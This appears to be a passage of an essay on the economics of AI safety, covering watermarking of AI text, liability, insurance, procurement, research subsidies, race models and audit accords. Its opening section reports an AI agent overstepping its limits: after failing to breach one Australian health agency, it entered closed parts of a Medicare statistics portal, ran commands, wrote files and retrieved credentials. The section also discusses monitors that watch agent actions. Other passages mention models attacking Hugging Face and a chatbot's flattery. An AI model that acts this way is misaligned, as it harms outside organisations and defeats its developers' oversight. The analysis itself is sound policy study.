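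The model had trouble finding the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and got into parts of the system that were closed to the public. It ran commands there, read internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The company's first notice to the government also reported no sign that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement said the model had retrieved some.

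A detector that sorted tasks by their description would almost certainly have put this one in the harmless 99%, because the danger came from what the model did when it got stuck. This is a serious problem for the idea of a concentrated safety tax, at least for agents that can reach systems outside the company's control.

Sorting individual actions would have worked better. A monitor that watched for failed attempts to get past access controls, like those at the other agency, could have stopped the run or passed it to a more expensive checker. A simple list of permitted addresses might not have helped, because the agent had a legitimate reason to visit the Medicare portal, which published the sort of figures it was looking for. It also got in through the portal's public interface.

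OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring and added network restrictions, including controls to block live internet access. These limits are less convenient for research tasks than a sandbox is for coding, because an agent with no live connection can't look up anything its developers haven't saved for it. In this case, the safer design makes the agent less useful and mostly protects outsiders.

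### Whether incidents change demand

Nielsen's example of the Comet airliner suggests that an accident can turn customers towards a safer product, but the Medicare breach gave them little opportunity to switch. The model was not on sale, so nobody could have prevented the breach by buying a different agent, and the portal belonged to a government agency that had no part in the experiment. Customers had no obviously safer supplier to turn to either, since Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) notes that agents from Anthropic, a major competitor, had also broken into other organisations' websites.

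Sales figures show no sign of a retreat from agents, though they cover too short a time to settle the question. *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's business with other companies doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July, early in that quarter. But the public learned of the Medicare breach only in late September, near the end of the quarter, and sales might have grown faster without the two incidents.

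The incidents have changed OpenAI's costs more visibly. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that work on alignment now took a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing, after a substantial increase. OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for other cases, and it had notified more than 100 organisations. At that rate, the search costs as much as LawZero's initial funding every two months. A company that expects to pay for such a search after another incident has a reason to spend money to prevent that incident, even if no customer asks it to.

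That reason is weaker if outsiders don't find out about a breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. It wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the message. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it.

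The clearest new demand for safety has come from the government. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that would enforce standards for the most advanced AI. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to manage serious risks, maintain security during development as well as after release, and quickly report agents that act against their developers' intentions. The development rule matters because the Medicare model was never released.

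Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, so the response seems to be driven more by concern about what a similar agent might do elsewhere. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a further proposal to make it a criminal offence not to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI failures from ordinary business policies. Together, these changes would make AI companies or their customers bear more of the harm. The government has not yet said how large the regulator's fines would be, which matters to companies deciding how closely to watch their agents.

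## Watermarks in AI-written text

When a company makes its AI-written text recognisable, much of the benefit goes to outsiders, as it does when the company keeps its agents under control. A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words, which lets a detector estimate how likely it is that the model wrote a passage. Teachers could use it to check essays and readers could use it to spot mass-produced propaganda, but few people would pay extra for a chatbot whose work others can identify. By 2024 Google and OpenAI each had a working method. Google added its watermark to its Gemini chatbot, while OpenAI held its own back until after a European law took effect.

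### How the pattern gets into the text

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. After "The weather today was cold and", it might give "overcast" 60% and "grey" 40%. Either word will do, so a random number normally decides between them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermark changes only the source of the randomness. The software computes it from a secret key and the last few words, and anyone who has the key can later check whether a passage is consistent with it.

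Google's method, SynthID-Text, chooses words through a kind of tournament. The key gives every possible next word a hidden score of 0 or 1, which depends on the preceding words. The model draws two candidates using its normal probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if they tie.

Averaged over many sentences, this does not change how often the model uses each word. In the weather example, the model draws "overcast" twice 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and one of each word 48% of the time. When it draws one of each, both are equally likely to be chosen, so it writes "overcast" in 36% + 24% = 60% of cases, the same as its original rate.

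The winning words, however, score 1 more often than by chance. If both candidates are the same word, which happens 52% of the time, the winner has a 50% chance of scoring 1. If they differ, the chance rises to 75%, because the winner scores 1 whenever either candidate does. Overall, the chosen word scores 1 in 62% of cases (0.52 × 50% + 0.48 × 75%), compared with 50% in text written without the key. Google's full version runs many rounds for each word, which strengthens the pattern.

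When only one word is right, both candidates are the same and the tournament has no effect. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker mark than essays. A person's own text also carries a weaker mark after a model lightly proofreads it, because the model chose only a few of the words.

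An older design, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, splits the possible next words into a "green list" and a "red list", as Adobe describes. The model then picks green words more often than it otherwise would. A stronger bias towards green words makes the watermark easier to detect but does more harm to the writing.

### Why longer passages are easier to detect

A single token can't show that a text is watermarked, since half of all tokens score 1 by chance. Watermarked text might score 1 on only 60% of its tokens, because the model sometimes has little choice of token.

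| Length in tokens | Tokens scoring 1, unmarked text | Tokens scoring 1, marked text | Chance that unmarked text scores as high as marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 15 | 21% |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 2.8% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 0.004% |

The surplus grows in proportion to the length of the text, but random variation grows only with the square root of the length. For *n* tokens, the surplus is 0.1 × *n* and the standard deviation is 0.5 × √*n*, so marked text averages 0.2 × √*n* standard deviations above unmarked text. That is one standard deviation at 25 tokens, two at 100 and four at 400.

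Whoever runs the detector has to choose a cut-off. If the cut-off allows 1% of unmarked passages to be wrongly flagged, the detector will catch about a third of marked passages at 100 tokens and about 95% at 400. OpenAI's current watermark performs similarly. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, with the same 1% target for false alarms, OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It does much worse on mathematics.

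A false alarm rate of 1% is high if a detector is used to accuse students. Suppose a university checks 10,000 answers of 400 tokens each, and 1,000 of them are watermarked. At OpenAI's rates, the detector would flag 950 of these and about 90 of the other 9,000, so about one flag in 12 would be wrong. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false flags but miss more watermarked answers, unless the answers were longer.

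### OpenAI's decision to wait

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a key-based watermark in 2022. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had a watermarking method ready to release. According to the report, which OODA Loop quotes in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, OpenAI's staff had debated the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one. A person familiar with the project said that releasing the tool was "just a matter of pressing a button."

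The Decoder reported that insiders put the method's accuracy at 99.9% when there was enough text. That figure is plausible for essays, since in the example above, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would catch more than 99.9% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens.

OpenAI had surveyed people about the idea in April 2023. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's summary of the results. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but 69% of ChatGPT users thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark "and a rival didn't".

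OpenAI publicly gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The company said it had put images and audio first because they were widely considered riskier than text. It doubted that the text watermark would stop people determined to avoid it, and warned that even a low rate of false positives would produce many errors across a large volume of text.

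The company was also concerned that a watermark could stigmatise the use of AI as a writing aid by people who are not native English speakers. Even a perfectly accurate detector could harm them. If a researcher wrote a paper herself and had ChatGPT rework the English, the paper could be marked, and a reader might assume that the ideas came from the machine too. Staff who wanted to release the tool said such arguments were minor compared with the good it could do.

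The Journal reported that OpenAI employees were torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users, though the survey does not prove that OpenAI held the watermark back for commercial reasons. People often overstate how they would react to a change, and using ChatGPT less is not the same as leaving. Still, OpenAI had good reason to take the survey answers seriously, because ChatGPT was its main product.

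### Google's test on 20 million responses

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May that it was adding its watermark to text from the Gemini app and website. In October, it published a study of the method in *Nature* and released the software for other developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers believed Gemini's was the first watermark for generated text to be used on a large scale.

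The study compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Anthropic, which now uses a version of the method, says the ratings showed no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled test, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Nature Asia reports that the extra computing was negligible. These results apply to the version that preserves the model's probabilities. SynthID-Text also has a "distortionary" mode, which makes the mark easier to detect but slightly lowers quality.

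Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested a range of watermarks and concluded that they still made models less useful, which was holding back their adoption. This finding and Google's can both be true, because Google tested one carefully tuned method on its own users' conversations. Thumbs-up ratings are also a crude measure that could miss small faults, though a large drop in quality would have been hard to miss across 20 million responses.

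Google's result is consistent with OpenAI's survey. The Gemini ratings measured whether the watermark made the text worse, while OpenAI's survey measured how people would feel about using a product that could reveal their use of AI. Even a watermark that nobody can see in the text may drive customers away once they know about it.

### Why one company marked its text and the other did not

Suppose OpenAI earned $1bn a year from the users it surveyed, and the 30% who said they would use ChatGPT less cut their spending by a tenth on average. The watermark would cost OpenAI $30m a year. Suppose it also saved teachers, publishers and others $100m by preventing harm that OpenAI would not have paid for. The result under the adoption rule would be −30 − 0 + 0, or −$30m.

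OpenAI's loss from watermarking depends on what its rivals do. If every chatbot had a watermark, unhappy users would have no better alternative and OpenAI might lose almost nothing. But any one company could attract those users by dropping its watermark, so a voluntary agreement would be fragile. Willison made a similar point in 2024, writing that with several good models available, a watermark put its maker at a disadvantage and didn't stop cheating, because cheaters could use a different model.

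Google faced the same competition as OpenAI but still watermarked its text. Google said it wanted to reduce harms such as misinformation and phishing, but OpenAI could have given the same reason. Differences between the companies' businesses explain Google's decision better, though this is only an inference. Google earned most of its money from advertising, so it could withstand losing some Gemini users. It also runs the largest search engine, where any method of recognising AI-written pages would be useful. It already had a watermark for images, so adding one for text was a small step.

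Google may also have expected to lose fewer users. OpenAI's survey asked about technology for catching cheats, whereas Google presented its watermark as part of a broader set of tools for labelling AI content. Releasing the software did not give teachers the key needed to detect Gemini's watermark. Gemini has since gained hundreds of millions of users, so the watermark can't have put many people off, though most users have probably never heard of it.

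A watermark can also benefit its owner directly. Dang and colleagues describe it as a defence against rivals who train a cheaper model on another model's answers, because the copy may reproduce the watermark's pattern. This gives any leading AI company a reason unrelated to teachers or readers to watermark its text, so it doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI chose differently.

### The European marking duty

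Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The Act allows fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for companies that don't comply. Because the same duty applies to competitors, a company that marks its text no longer has to worry that law-abiding rivals in Europe will leave theirs unmarked.

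The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market four more months. That extension ended on 2 December.

Anthropic announced in August that its new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text. The company said the change was to comply with the AI Act, and that about 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on marking. It is applying the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

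Some customers objected to the watermarks. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool should not sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed clues about a text's origin. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press office's own release could carry an AI signature if the office used Claude to tidy or translate it. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions, which fits OpenAI's survey. However, complaints on social media do not reliably show how many people left permanently.

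Experts who helped write the code reject the complaint about quality. Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield, one of these experts, says in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters discussed a threshold with the main AI companies and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own system, textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the system as a response to the Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the watermark will cover eligible users in the EU. Business customers who use the API can switch it on anywhere in the world, but OpenAI has not made it a global default. The company therefore watermarks text mainly where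 its competitors must do so too.

Most of the people the watermark is supposed to help still can't check for it. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations apply to use its detector, citing the risk of errors. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service. Restricting access protects students from careless accusations and also helps the company keep users who worry about being caught. One of the five criteria in the European Commission's (2026) study of marking techniques is accessibility, meaning how easily people can check for a mark and interpret the result.

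### California's law leaves out text

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and offer the public a free tool to check for it. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the law's start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duty began, and added duties for large online platforms from January 2027.

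European users of ChatGPT do not have a free public detector for text. The marking and detection duties in California's SB 942 do not cover text, so they do not reduce the disadvantage that worried OpenAI in 2023. A student in California who asks ChatGPT for an essay still gets one without a watermark by default.

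## Liability, insurance, purchasing and subsidy as ways to make safety pay

European law made watermarking less costly for each company by requiring its competitors to do it too. Courts, insurers, large customers and research funders can also change what a company earns from a safer design. How much they need to change this depends partly on how hard the companies are competing.

### What theory predicts about races

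Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays completion.

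In this model, more competition makes AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed. Spending on safety delays any firm, but it also makes a firm with many rivals less likely to win.

Once enough firms are racing to build AGI, they keep racing even though the winner should expect a loss. Suppose winning is worth $40bn, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $100bn no matter who caused it. A firm that stays out faces a 30% chance that the others cause a catastrophe, an expected loss of $30bn. If it joins, the chance rises to 33%, but the firm has a one in four chance of winning if nothing goes wrong. Its expected result is then 0.67 × 0.25 × $40bn − $33bn, or −$26.3bn, which is a smaller loss than staying out, so it joins. Yet even a firm certain to finish first would expect to lose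 about $6bn. UChicago Harris (2026) suggests that this helps explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in going faster. A rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on each one to race.

Whether extra resources make AI development safer also depends on the number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work, but raises it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few companies.

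An earlier model reached a related result about the price of computing. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each firm buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance:

**s = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ**

**performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β**

Here *s* is the odds that the firm causes no disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* are constants, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Higher computing prices raise safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

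Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a price rise makes every firm halve its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, *s* rises from 4 to 4.76, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 83%. If θ is 0.5, *s* falls to 3.36 and the chance falls to 77%. So a tax on chips helps if extra performance undermines safety faster than extra safety work restores it, and does harm otherwise. Jensen and colleagues found much less research on how computing improves safety than on how it improves performance, so it is hard to know which case applies.

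Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how strong the pressure to race could be. He calculated how much a month's delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before an AI company will accept it:

**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

*N* is the number of companies (3), *r* is the monthly loss from waiting (0.25%), κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves a company's odds of winning (0.075), and π is the size of the commercial prize relative to everything at stake (0.5). The first term is three times *r*, or 0.75%, because each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Competition for the prize adds 7.5%, bringing the total to about 8.3%. Companies acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

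In Gan's main scenario, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 6%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the model's parameter κ so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed, so the result isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. When he started from a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowered it to about 4%, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

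### Better techniques and larger sacrifices

Someone who wants a developer to be safer can give it better safety techniques or persuade it to sacrifice more for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls the second option increasing the safety budget.

Suppose a developer is willing to give up 5% of a product's usefulness to run a monitor that catches half of all dangerous actions. Researchers could improve the monitor so that it catches 80% with the same loss of usefulness. Or they could persuade the developer to give up 10% and add a second monitor that catches half of what the first one misses, for a total of 75%. A developer could give up much more usefulness than this, up to refusing to release a model at all.

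Companies in a race may respond to better safety techniques by moving faster, which cancels part of the benefit. Gan modeled a case in which safety research became 25% more productive. At the original speed, the risk of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to 63%. But the companies sped up, and the risk fell only to 66%, which eliminated about a quarter of the gain.

How well a developer spends its safety budget also depends on who applies the pressure. According to Redwood Research, a developer that is itself concerned about the risks, or that negotiates with employees who understand them, will tend to choose the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. A developer trying to satisfy a regulator, an outside assessor or the public will choose whatever satisfies them, which may do little for safety. Courts, insurers and customers are also outsiders, so they will do the most good when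 they ask for safeguards they can check themselves.

### Liability and the size of the firm

If victims can sue for their losses, a company has to count harm to outsiders as its own cost. A court doesn't need to know which design is best, because the company has a reason to find the cheapest way to avoid paying. This works until the harm exceeds what the company can pay, a problem lawyers call judgment-proofness.

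Suppose a company with $100bn in assets could spend $500m a year on a safeguard that would cut the annual chance of an accident from 0.3% to 0.1%.

| Harm if the accident happens | Harm avoided per year | Saving to the company | Result for the company | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $200m | $200m | −$300m | −$300m |
| $1tn | $2bn | $200m | −$300m | +$1.5bn |
| $10tn | $20bn | $200m | −$300m | +$19.5bn |

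The company is right to reject the safeguard in the first row, since it costs more than it saves. In the other two rows the safeguard is well worth having, but the company still rejects it because it can't lose more than $100bn. The most it could actually pay may be even lower, because much of an AI company's value comes from expected future profits, which would shrink after a disaster, when victims would need the money.

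The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. In the second row, victims of the accident could never collect $900bn of their losses. If there were typically 200 lesser incidents with the same cause for each such disaster, courts could add $4.5bn to the damages for each lesser incident, and the company would face the full expected cost. But no court could know that ratio with any confidence, and heavy damages for near misses would give companies more reason to hide them. Even without that incentive, OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

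Liability also serves some victims better than others. A user harmed by a chatbot can identify the company that made it, and some users have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o's flattery. But a business that loses money to malicious software may never find out which model wrote it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces already reinforce liability where products harm their own buyers and where losses are small. Liability therefore tends to work best for accidents that companies already had other reasons to prevent.

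### What insurers can price

An insurer can turn a rare loss into a regular bill. In the earlier example of an office assistant, the ordinary agent caused expected losses of $200 per 1,000 tasks, and the safer design, CaMeL, cost $160 more to supply. Many customers would ignore a loss that happens once in 100,000 tasks. But if an insurer charged $200 to cover the ordinary agent and almost nothing to cover CaMeL, customers would see that the safer design was about $40 cheaper overall.

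The insurer needs records of past losses to set those prices. A million insured tasks would produce about ten losses if the true rate were one in 100,000, and about one if it were one in a million, so an insurer could soon tell the two rates apart. It can't do this for catastrophes, because ten years without one would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance as high as 26%. An insurer that knows only that the annual risk is between almost zero and 26% has no basis for offering one developer a discount for a safer architecture.

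Insurance can also make firms less careful, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it with measures such as making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting their safety practices, or refusing cover to firms that don't follow a standard. Trout describes cases where such measures reduced harm overall. He also cites cases where insurers underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and conceal information.

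Insurers have so far dealt mostly with routine losses from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let them leave claims related to generative AI out of ordinary business policies. Other insurers sell separate cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. If a customer-service chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policyholder could have a claim. The insurer can price this risk because it can measure the change in accuracy.

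The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and offers insurance to companies whose agents pass the audit. A certifier that also pays for losses loses money when it approves a dangerous product, which gives it a reason to be strict that an ordinary certifier lacks. But AIUC also earns more if businesses believe they need its certificate. Insurers that exclude AI have commercial motives as well, since an exclusion creates demand for a separate policy. An exclusion is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous, and may show only that the insurer doesn't know how to price the risk.

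Trout thinks insurance could do the most good in catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, which ordinary policies usually don't cover. He doesn't expect the market to provide this cover by itself. He suggests that the law require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to check on them. The rule would forbid developers from using an insurer they owned alone, because they would only be moving money between their own accounts.

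Nuclear power is a partial precedent. American reactor owners must buy private insurance, and after a large enough accident they must all contribute to the damages. That cost is spread across dozens of reactors, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and a $1tn loss could ruin them all. Trout's research received no funding from AIUC, but his employer's industry would probably gain from an insurance requirement. His case for a single specialised insurer also depends on that insurer being able to judge risks that nobody has measured yet.

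### Requirements from large customers

A large customer can refuse to buy a product without a particular safeguard. Suppose a safer design costs $50m to develop, and no individual customer will pay more than a few thousand dollars extra for it. A government can make the design worth building by requiring it in a contract that brings the supplier $60m in profit. The supplier can then offer the design to everyone else, because the contract has covered the development cost.

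Government purchasing seems to have helped airbags spread. In the mid-1980s the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag, when American manufacturers were selling hardly any cars with airbags. The order gave Ford practice in making them and the public some evidence of how they performed. But a federal rule on crash protection came into force for every manufacturer a few years later, so the purchase doesn't fully explain their spread.

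Government purchasing rules could have strengthened the official advice on memory-safe languages, which carried no penalty for companies that ignored it. If agencies had bought only software whose new components were written in a memory-safe language, suppliers that kept using C would have lost sales. Anyone with access to the source code could also have checked compliance easily, whereas a contract requiring an "aligned" model would be much harder to enforce.

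Large customers can also lead an industry to adopt the wrong design, as the US Navy may have done with its compact submarine reactors. A defence ministry that buys AI mainly for speed could give a similar advantage to a design that is hard to oversee.

Business customers have less reason than governments to protect third parties. When businesses set requirements for the AI they buy, as banks do when they require credit models to be explainable, they are likely to spread safeguards that protect themselves from losses.

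### Paying for the research

Public or charitable money can cut the cost of a safer design before any company has to choose it. The benefit can be large compared with the grant, because every company can use the results. If a $20m research programme cuts the extra cost of a safeguard by $6m a year at each of five companies, together they save $30m a year, but no single company saves enough in the first year to pay for the programme itself. Mozilla's spending on Rust worked in this way.

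A funder gets the most for its money by supporting work that companies would not do anyway. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) categorized 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Area of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
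| Making models reliable on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designing systems to be safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Building models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 0 |

Companies published most of their safety research on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more pleasant to use. Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial motives for safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulations and a more useful product. They expected these motives to remain weak for research on deliberately misbehaving models, interactions between AI systems and safety by design, so they thought progress in these areas might be slow without outside money.

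The count leaves out any research the companies kept secret, and it is more than two years old. Research on limiting untrustworthy models has grown since then, as companies have had to control agents that act on their own, which fits the idea that research follows commercial need. Safety by design, the category closest to many of the safer architectures in earlier sections, made up only 3% of the papers.

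Subsidising a company is different from paying for a technique. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy to one firm can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because rivals become practically unable to compete and the favoured firm can then use its cheap computing for safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely if it puts the favoured firm slightly ahead, because its rivals may then cut corners to keep up.

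Subsidising a firm that cares more about safety does not reliably make AI safer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, subsidising the more cautious firm helped when its rivals greatly underestimated how hard safety is and only the winner could cause a disaster. When the firms' views differed only modestly, the subsidy often reduced safety. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many sets of parameter values but did not prove them in general. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that the firm wants only to win. A firm that also gained from building powerful AI sooner might spend part of the money on speed.

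Governments could instead build AI themselves. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious public project can lower the overall risk and encourage private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Such a project would need a real chance of winning to influence private companies, and that would cost far more than a research grant.

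### Whether safety wins customers

These tools would matter less if safety were itself a selling point. Anthropic has long argued that it can start a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company attracts customers and talented staff, and its rivals then have to copy its practices.

Competition can lead even companies that care nothing for safety to adopt a safeguard, provided customers can see it and want it. Suppose the safeguard costs each company $40m a year, and the first to adopt it takes $60m of business from the others. The others then adopt it to win that business back. All of them now pay $40m and gain nothing, but each keeps the safeguard because dropping it would save $40m and lose $60m of business.

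The evidence that customers reward safety is mostly about their own safety. People have bid generously for data protection, and Anthropic says its focus on safety wins it business, but users also preferred flattering chatbots, and some left Claude over its watermark. Customers might therefore push the industry towards reliable products that keep their data private. There is much less evidence that they would reward a company for guarding against catastrophes.

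Rivals have sometimes followed a company's lead on safety. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy requiring stronger safeguards for its models as their abilities became more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. This is the best evidence for the race to the top, but governments were pressing for such policies at the same time, and Anthropic's example might have had less effect without that pressure. The British government asked leading companies to describe their safety practices before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

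Economic models give some support to the idea that when one firm slows down, its rivals do too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that this happens if the firm's commitment to going more slowly is credible. Gan's model showed a similar but limited effect. When one of the three companies in the model cut its research to the level set by a common rule, the other two reduced the share of their computing they spent on making AI more capable only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe fell from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

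Such a commitment also has to be credible. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Gan cites Amodei's writing for the objection that a company that slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival. This worry is reasonable, and Gan's figures suggest that pausing alone would achieve fairly little. But the same worry gave rivals good reason to doubt the commitment from the start. A company that intends to pause only if its competitors do is asking for a common rule rather than leading by example.

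On 18 November 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what a safe company would do. The statement shows that a reputation for safety invites closer criticism, which could help keep a company honest, but it doesn't show whether customers care.

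### Audits under the White House Accord

Customers might care more about safety if they could compare companies on it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summing up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

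The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they will each hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

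According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Medicare breach was a failure of this kind. Business customers would also like to know how often such failures happen, because they give AI agents access to their own systems.

An audit can help only if it separates safe products from unsafe ones. In an earlier example, buyers would pay $110 for a product they knew to be safe and $100 for one they knew to be unsafe, and the safe version cost $7 more to make. Suppose half the products are safe, and buyers see only whether each one passed its audit.

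| | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Unsafe products that pass | 40% | 5% |
| Price of a product that passes | $107.04 | $109.50 |
| Price of a product that fails | $100.77 | $100.50 |
| Average price of a safe product | $106.73 | $109.05 |
| Average price of an unsafe product | $103.28 | $100.95 |
| Extra revenue from being safe | $3.45 | $8.10 |

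With the strict auditor, a safe product earns $8.10 more than an unsafe one, which covers the extra $7 it costs. With the lenient auditor, it earns only $3.45 more, so the company is better off selling the unsafe version, even though the auditor correctly passes nearly every safe product. Under the Accord, each company will choose its own auditor and may prefer one that isn't too strict. If all six companies pass, customers will learn only that each met some minimum standard.

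Customers may not even learn that much, because the Accord does not require the companies to publish the results. Gan also points out that the Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, audits that raised the share of computing that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the companies would also race faster. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4%.

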